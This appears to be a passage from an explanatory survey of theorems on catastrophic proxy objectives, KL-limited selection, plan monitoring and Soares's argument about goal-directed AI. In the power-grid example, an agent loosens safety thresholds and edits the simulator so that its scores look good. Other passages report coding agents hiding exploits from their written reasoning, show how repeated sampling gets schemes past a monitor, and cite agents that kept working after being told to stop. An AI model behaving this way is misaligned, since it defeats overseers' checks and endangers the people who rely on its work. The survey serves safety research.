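Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later called a lower baseline of this kind problematic, because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually achieve. They replaced it with "orthogonal value", the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection to human preferences. In the video game Minecraft, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks, or one containing only air. The upper baseline became the value of deploying no agent at all. Performance *V* is then η-catastrophic if

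$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

where $V^{\perp}$ is the orthogonal value, $V^{\emptyset}$ is the value with no agent, and η runs from 0 to 1. In a small grid world that the paper works through, $V^{\emptyset}$ is about 7.8 and $V^{\perp}$ is 0. An agent that achieves 7.7 has done the equivalent of knocking over a vase. One that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefits of past and future human activity, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

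### How much information a safe objective needs

In the original model, the designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns this perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Theorem 1 gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain for the average result to reach the safety threshold $V^{\dagger}$:

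$$I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^{\dagger})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the true reward $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. The other factor is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability $V^{\dagger}$ and one whose probability of heads is set by the primordial value $\bar V$ and its standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. This factor is large when unrelated goals almost never lead to good outcomes.

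A toy case in the paper shows why the bound divides by $p_{\text{att}}$. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, one in 1,000 is safe, and one in a million is attainable. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which the agent can reach. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so for a 50% chance of safety, the outcome with the highest proxy reward must be safe in half of the groups. Raising each group's chance of this from 0.1% to 50% takes about 4 bits, or about 4 million bits for all the groups.

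The largest set of human comparisons used in the reward-model experiments of 2026 had 300,000 comparisons, which supply at most 300,000 bits because each answer is one of two choices. In the toy case, an agent optimizing a proxy built only from those comparisons would reach a safe outcome at most about 6% of the time. This could happen even in a world where 90% of randomly chosen policies are safe, in which case the danger would come from the agent's competence.

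### The power grid

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. If the agent does nothing, people keep running the grid as before. Even random actions would do little harm, since writing a code change that anyone would accept takes some skill.

Now suppose the agent's reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so these shutdowns stop. The simulation would reveal the added risk, so the agent changes the simulator too. It then scores very well on both measures until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout.

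The agent's two moves resemble exploits that researchers have already seen, such as editing tests or removing a detector's markers. The harm differs because of what the software controls. An engineer who thought of this failure could add a rule against it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that a blackout in one city is bad would then give a scorer no information about blackouts in other cities. Real scorers often generalize badly, but still far better than this assumption implies.

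Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by dividing the outcomes into cells. The agent can generalize perfectly within a cell and not at all between cells, and $p_{\text{att}}$ becomes the chance that the agent can reach a given cell, rather than a given outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this makes little difference, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If that is always true, the multiplier stays at a million.

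The argument depends heavily on that step. Suppose a cell contains ten million outcomes in which the grid works normally, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then almost certainly reach at least one of them, and the multiplier falls from a million to about 1. A low bound wouldn't prove that the objective is safe, but the theorem would no longer show that a safe one is impractical. Which case is closer to reality depends on whether broad descriptions such as "the grid works and nobody tampered with the tests" cover most of what matters, and whether a scorer can recognize when they are true.

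The paper's estimate for the coding agent is also open to question. By that estimate, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the bound is on the information needed to find some safe outcome, which can be much less than the information needed to describe it fully. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, pointing to a safe one takes about ten bits, and it would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were astronomically rare.

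Another assumption is that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. People have spent centuries making good outcomes easier to reach and bad ones harder, with circuit breakers, locked doors and laws. An agent strong enough to get around all these safeguards would remove much of that advantage, but most agents are not that strong.

The objective is also fixed in the model, whereas developers often change a scorer after they find an exploit. As a remedy, Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning, in which the agent asks about outcomes it is unsure of and the designer corrects it along the way. This works if mistakes show up early and can be undone. In the power-grid story, the agent has disabled the simulation that would have shown the mistake.

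Finally, the agent in the theorem finds the best possible policy for its proxy, while a program that picks from 1,000 emails optimizes far less. Marklund and colleagues also leave open whether their conclusions apply to models whose weights stay frozen after training. Such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it, although a wrapper around it may be.

### Catastrophes that exist and catastrophes that are likely

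*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming independent rewards. In one example, an agent sets two railway switches. The table shows how much people value each setting and how much the agent values it.

| Switch setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
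| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but an unlimited optimizer would still choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how closely training requires the agent's values to match human ones. They construct one by taking the human values and adding a very thin spike of high reward at the worst possible outcome. A test that samples outcomes will almost certainly miss the spike, but an unlimited search will find it.

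They also consider an agent whose proxy goal includes everything people care about, but in different proportions. A restaurant agent that optimizes for both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. In their model, such a proxy can be partly catastrophic whenever one of the efficient trade-offs is very bad for people.

These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one, and that the spiked proxy isn't very natural. A limited search might also miss the spike. Suppose an agent controls 20 switches, which have about a million possible settings, and its only error is that it ranks the worst one highest. An exact optimizer always chooses that setting, but an agent that picks the best of 1,000 random settings chooses it only about 0.1% of the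 time.

A more natural mistake is to reward a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a business agent earns 100 points for each finished project and 5 points for each day it spends building up cash, because its raters like to see money in reserve. If a project takes 100 days, finishing projects earns 1 point a day, so the agent gets five times as many points by building up cash and never finishing a project.

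Other theorems are meant to show that agents with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to recent results of this kind, including one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Like the theorems about proxies, power-seeking theorems rely on assumptions about agents, goals and environments, and apply to real ones only if those assumptions hold.

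### The Goldilocks result

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. In their setup, an agent starts from harmless, uninformed policies and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from them. A parameter λ sets the optimization pressure, and the solution is the tilted distribution with β = 1/λ. Under the theorem, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than contemporary value.

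The proof uses a proxy equal to the true reward, scaled down by a constant *k*, plus independent noise. At zero pressure, the average true value $\hat V_\lambda$ rises at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\hat V_\lambda}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=0} = k\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}(\text{true value of a starting policy})\right]$$

This is positive if some of the starting policies are better than others, so a little pressure helps even when the proxy is nearly all noise. It is the rising part of the overoptimization curve, in a more general setting. The theorem doesn't give the size of the benefit or the point where it ends, and a proxy that favored bad policies from the start would do harm at any pressure.

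A wrapped predictor starts from a model that imitates people. This model is far more useful than an untrained network, and a small amount of selection may be enough to make it valuable. But it can also write competent plans for doing harm, which an untrained network can't. The theorem assumes that the starting point is safe, but for a wrapped predictor this has to be checked.

### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

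Suppose a predictor writes a particular catastrophic plan once in a billion attempts, and the scorer ranks that plan above everything else. The next table shows how often different selection methods could return it.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of returning the plan |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 0 | 1 in a billion |
| Best-of-1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in a million |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | 6.9 | 1 in a million |
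| Any method that limits only KL divergence | 5.9 | up to 32% |
| Best of 8 at each of 20 steps | up to 24.1 | up to 54% |

Best-of-1,000 is reassuring because it can't make any plan more than 1,000 times as likely. A limit on KL divergence alone is much weaker because it restricts an average, so a method can concentrate all the permitted divergence on one extreme plan. The KL penalty in ordinary training from human feedback, which *explained simply quantilizers* mentions as a related idea, therefore doesn't provide a quantilizer's guarantee. Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as quantilizers, which limit optimization directly.

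The last row assumes that the plan's improbability is spread evenly over the 20 steps, so each step is fairly ordinary given the ones before it.

All the figures also depend on the predictor's one-in-a-billion rate, which can change. A stronger model may produce the plan much more often, and training on outcomes may already have made it common. In an agent loop, feedback can raise the rate without any training. A grid agent might almost never propose changing the simulator at the start of a task, but propose it often after reading that the simulation has failed for the tenth time. The overall risk also grows with the number of runs. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on each run is likely to cause one if people run it several million times.

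### Readable plans and goals in words

Some defenders of language-model agents think these agents could be among the easiest advanced AI systems to keep safe. The model at the center has weak goals or none. The wrapper stores the task, plans and memories as text, so a person or a second model can read a proposal to loosen a safety threshold before the agent carries it out.

Long schemes should be easier to catch than short ones, because they need more suspicious steps. If a monitor independently detects each suspicious step half the time, a scheme with ten of them goes undetected about once in 1,000 attempts. But a program that keeps drawing new schemes until one passes the monitor would find one within 1,000 attempts about 62% of the time. The monitor would also do much worse if its mistakes were related, for instance because every step had an innocent explanation. Coding agents have already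 left exploits out of their written reasoning or described them as legitimate. Readable plans are easier to monitor than plans formed only in a system's weights, but this advantage is largest when nobody selects or trains the system for plans that look acceptable.

Stating goals in words weakens the argument that a safe objective takes too many bits to specify. An instruction to keep the grid reliable draws on everything the model has learned about what people mean by "reliable", which can be far more information than a designer could supply in comparisons. But this information helps only if it affects what the system selects. A model may correctly predict that the operators want a working simulator, while the wrapper keeps whichever change produces the fewest outages.

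### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

Nate Soares, of MIRI, argues that the reassuring features of language models will disappear as they get better at long tasks. He says a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps steering toward it despite obstacles, whatever happens inside the system. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there against many different defenses. Soares considers it nearly a tautology that a system that reliably finishes large real-world projects must keep steering toward its goal, since such projects keep producing surprises.

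He makes two more claims with less argument. The first is that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its developers trained it on or the one its users request, just as humans evolved to want good meals and friends rather than as many descendants as possible. The second is that a system good at removing obstacles may treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

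The first claim fits wrapped predictors well. A sales agent that changes its emails until sales recover wants sales in Soares's sense, even if the model inside is only predicting text. One critic sees no reason to accept Soares's argument and predicts that AI can do long tasks without general goals that carry over between situations. This critic expects most real-world agency to come from wrappers that prompt for it, not from the model itself. Others reply to Soares that a system can skillfully pursue goals that people give it without having any of its own.

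These objections weaken his further claims more than his first, which concerns only how the whole system behaves. Persistence within one task doesn't imply a goal that lasts across tasks, and a loop that ends when its program stops calling the model can't resist being stopped unless it has access to that program. But newer agents run searches that no wrapper specifies, so the critic's expectation looks less secure than it did in 2023.

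The same critic asked Soares for predictions that could prove him wrong, and offered some of their own. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random one from a bookstore and, if that happened, an 85% chance that a model about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. The two sides had no agreed way to measure "tool-like", which Soares's defenders thought was most of the disagreement. Writing a long novel is also a weak test of Soares's claim, because the world doesn't interfere while the model is writing.

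### Evidence that would change the picture

A better test would keep a flawed scorer fixed and replace the model with more capable ones. Researchers could do this in a sealed simulation of a company or a power grid and compare the results with a run without an agent. The theorems would gain support if stronger models first beat that baseline and then fell far below it, and would lose support if stronger models did less damage because they understood what the designer meant. Existing results are mixed. GPT-4 inflated essay scores less than GPT-3.5 did, but one of the newest models in METR's tests had the highest detected rate of cheating.

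Researchers could also repair every exploit they find and count how many new ones appear. If the count soon fell to nearly zero, even under much stronger search, the claim that there are too many failures to list would look doubtful in practice. If new and more serious exploits kept appearing, that would support the claim. Testing scorers on outcomes chosen to be unfamiliar would help show whether real generalization is closer to the broad cells that make safety feasible or to the independent outcomes of Theorem 1.

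Testing Soares's claim about shutdown requires agents that work for days and could interfere with their own off switch. If they still stopped promptly when told to, even close to finishing, that would count against the claim. It would be strong evidence for the claim if resistance became more common as tasks got longer and appeared under several different wrappers. The research agents that kept resubmitting their work after the researchers told them to stop already provide one small piece of evidence for it.
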